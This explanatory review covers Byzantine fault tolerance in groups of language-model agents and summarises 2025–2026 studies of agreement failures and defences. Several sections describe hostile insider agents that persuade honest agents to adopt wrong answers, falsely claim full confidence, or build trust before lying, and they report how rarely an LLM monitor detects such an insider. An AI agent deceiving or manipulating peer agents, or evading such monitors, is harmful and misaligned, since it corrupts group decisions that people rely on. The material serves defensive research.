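An honest majority does not guarantee agreement, because a Byzantine member can tell different members different things. Suppose A must send the same order to B and C. B receives "yes" from A, but C reports that A told it "no". B cannot tell whether A sent two different orders or C is lying.

A fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A told them, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If A is honest and C lies, B and D each still have two correct reports. If A lies, the other three are honest and see the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

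The theorem assumes that every member can communicate with every other, that messages arrive on time, that recipients know who sent them, and that honest members follow the prescribed procedure exactly. Groups of language models fit the last assumption badly, even if the network works perfectly. An honest model may respond differently to the same messages on different occasions, and a persuasive argument may lead it to spread a Byzantine member's answer.

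The theorem also guarantees only that the honest members agree, not that they are right. If we count every wrong answer as a fault, a group of nine can tolerate two wrong members. But if nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time, three or more are wrong on 54% of questions.

### Groups that fail to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 when none of them had a preference among the numbers. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

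The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Even without Byzantine members, most groups failed.

| Games without Byzantine members | Successful agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that mentions possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that does not mention them | 75.4% |
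| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

A warning about saboteurs made agreement less likely even when no saboteurs were present. Honest agents may have become suspicious of one another and kept their own numbers longer.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games for each setting. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed games ran out of time, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. These failures occurred even though the Byzantine agents could not send different messages to different members, the ability that makes the classical problem so difficult.

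These groups were within the one-third bound when they had one to three Byzantine agents, so a suitable procedure could have guaranteed agreement. The voting rule probably contributed to the failures, because when three or four Byzantine agents refuse to vote to stop, the game can't end until all eight honest agents vote to stop.

Running out of time is better than making a wrong decision if the group can safely do nothing or ask a person, but it is a serious failure if the group has to act quickly. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one Byzantine strategy and two fairly small models from the same family, so more capable models may do better.

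### How members persuade one another

Agents can mislead one another even when none of them is malicious. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which of them had caused a failure. When they read one another's self-assessments before voting, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and the test. In a simulated trading firm, most of these self-assessments mentioned a harmless oddity in one analyst's data, and the group then often blamed that analyst instead of the agent that had caused the failure. Tian and colleagues found a similar effect with visible vote counts. The answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time when agents could see earlier votes, compared with 54% when they could not.

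A hostile member can use this influence to change other members' votes. If one of the nine agents in the earlier example always votes wrongly, the majority is still right 81% of the time. If it also persuades two others to vote wrongly, the figure falls to 42%.

Two studies from 2026 measured what such an insider can do. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed three honest agents running GPT-4o in groups of four and asked them to meet at the same position on a line within ten rounds. The three succeeded in 95% of games when the fourth member was also honest, in 86% when it was told to obstruct them, and in 83% when it was trained to do so. The results varied with the personalities assigned to the honest agents, and groups with one combination of personalities agreed more often with an insider than without one.

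In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with agents running Qwen3.5-9B. In a similar game, a trained insider reduced the share of successful games from 46% to 14%. In debates on multiple-choice questions, it reduced the accuracy of the three honest agents from 69% to 25%. The final vote excluded the insider, so it did all of this damage through persuasion.

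Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the debates and identified the insider in only 13% of them. It also accused some agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. Expelling whomever the monitor accused would therefore often remove an honest member. The insider's success also depended on which model the honest agents used. In the agreement game, the insider was ineffective against Gemma-3-12B, one of the six other models tested.

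### Weighting votes by confidence or reputation

One defence gives more influence to more confident agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a study in which this worked slightly better than a plain majority vote after the researchers had corrected for the agents' over- or underconfidence.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Their agents first adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, reportedly reached the right decision every time, even when six of seven agents were Byzantine. But they used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models answered them well and weak models badly. The "Byzantine" agents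 were weaker models, so the result is evidence about tolerating mistaken members rather than hostile ones.

A hostile agent can claim to be certain. If eight honest agents report 90% confidence in the right answer and one liar reports 100% confidence in another, the liar's answer has the highest average confidence. Lee and colleagues tested this with seven agents, one of which always claimed full confidence. The strongest members ran GPT-5. On 30 common-sense questions, the group was right only 17% of the time when every agent could hear all the others. Strategic members can exploit the same weakness, and in the experiment on reported confidence described earlier, models exaggerated when they benefited from it.

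Reputation is harder to fake because an agent has to earn it. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that gives less voting power to models with low trust scores. In the paper's tests, it resisted malicious models better than protocols with a fixed two-thirds threshold. However, a malicious agent could still build trust by answering minor questions honestly, then lie on an important one.

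### Judging the answers

Agents can instead judge one another's answers and ignore claims of confidence. In the method proposed by Lee and colleagues, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring ones if they score below its own answer, and then revises its answer. This raised the group's accuracy in the GPT-5 test from 17% to 83%.

They also tested four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol alongside three hostile ones on difficult mathematics problems. The honest majority was right 93% of the time with this method and 10% with confidence weighting. But the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before they communicated, so even the better method slightly reduced their accuracy. The hostile agents were also unsophisticated, since they only repeated wrong answers from a weaker model.

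Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separate the agents that write answers from those that evaluate them. Their system combines the evaluators' scores with a version of the median, so a few extreme scores have little effect. If four honest evaluators give an answer 82, 85, 88 and 90 points and a hostile one gives it 0, the average is 69 but the median is 85.

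On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, this system was right 71% of the time. Jo and Park report 64% for systems that accept one agent's proposal once two-thirds approve it, and 50% for those that require a majority, but they assumed which of the ranked answers would pass instead of running the votes. In a separate example with one question and eight honest evaluators, the system withstood six hostile evaluators and failed with seven. The hostile answers in this example contained advertisements, which made them easy to recognize.

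### Discarding extreme values

When a group has to agree on a number, it can discard extreme proposals without judging anyone's reasoning. Anand and Pappas tested this with 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. Each agent ignored the B highest and B lowest proposals before choosing its next number, where B was the number of Byzantine agents. In ten trials with four Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed 30% of the time without this filter and every time with it. Overestimating the number of Byzantine agents did no harm.

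The Byzantine agents were easy to remove because they had instructions to push towards the ends of the range and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing numbers within the honest agents' range could evade it. The method is also harder to apply to written plans and arguments, which have no natural highest and lowest values.

### Limiting who hears whom

A designer can also limit how many agents each member listens to. Lee and colleagues use networks in which every agent has more neighbours than it is allowed to discard, so filtering never cuts an agent off completely. In the agreement game that Ju and colleagues studied, the insider did the most damage when it could talk to every honest agent and was ineffective when it could reach only one.

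The strictest limit is to allow no discussion before the vote, so that an insider can influence the result only through its own vote. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since *Debate or Vote* found that voting alone usually did about as well as debating. Banning discussion does not help with mistakes that the agents share, and it is unsuitable for tasks that require agents to combine different information.

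### Defences against a trained insider

Ju and colleagues tested adapted versions of several of these defences against their insider. The table shows the honest agents' average accuracy in debates and the share of agreement games in which they all met at the same position.

| Defence | Debate, no insider | Debate, with insider | Agreement, no insider | Agreement, with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
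| None | 69% | 25% | 46% | 14% |
| Discarding extreme or outlying contributions | 68% | 46% | not applied | 23% |
| Confidence weighting | 68% | 32% | 72% | 14% |
| Scoring by the recipient | 68% | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| Training honest agents on attacks | 71% | 69% | not tested | not tested |

Discarding outliers worked best of the three filtering methods, but the honest agents in the debates still lost about a third of their accuracy. Scoring by the recipient was much less effective than in the tests by Lee and colleagues, probably because a well-argued wrong answer can get a high score. Scoring by the recipient also made the honest agents in the agreement game agree less often when there was no insider.

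Training was far more effective. Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents to keep the answers they had given when there was no insider, and this also protected the agents against an insider from an earlier study. But they did not retrain their own insider against the improved agents, so a more adaptive attacker might still persuade them.
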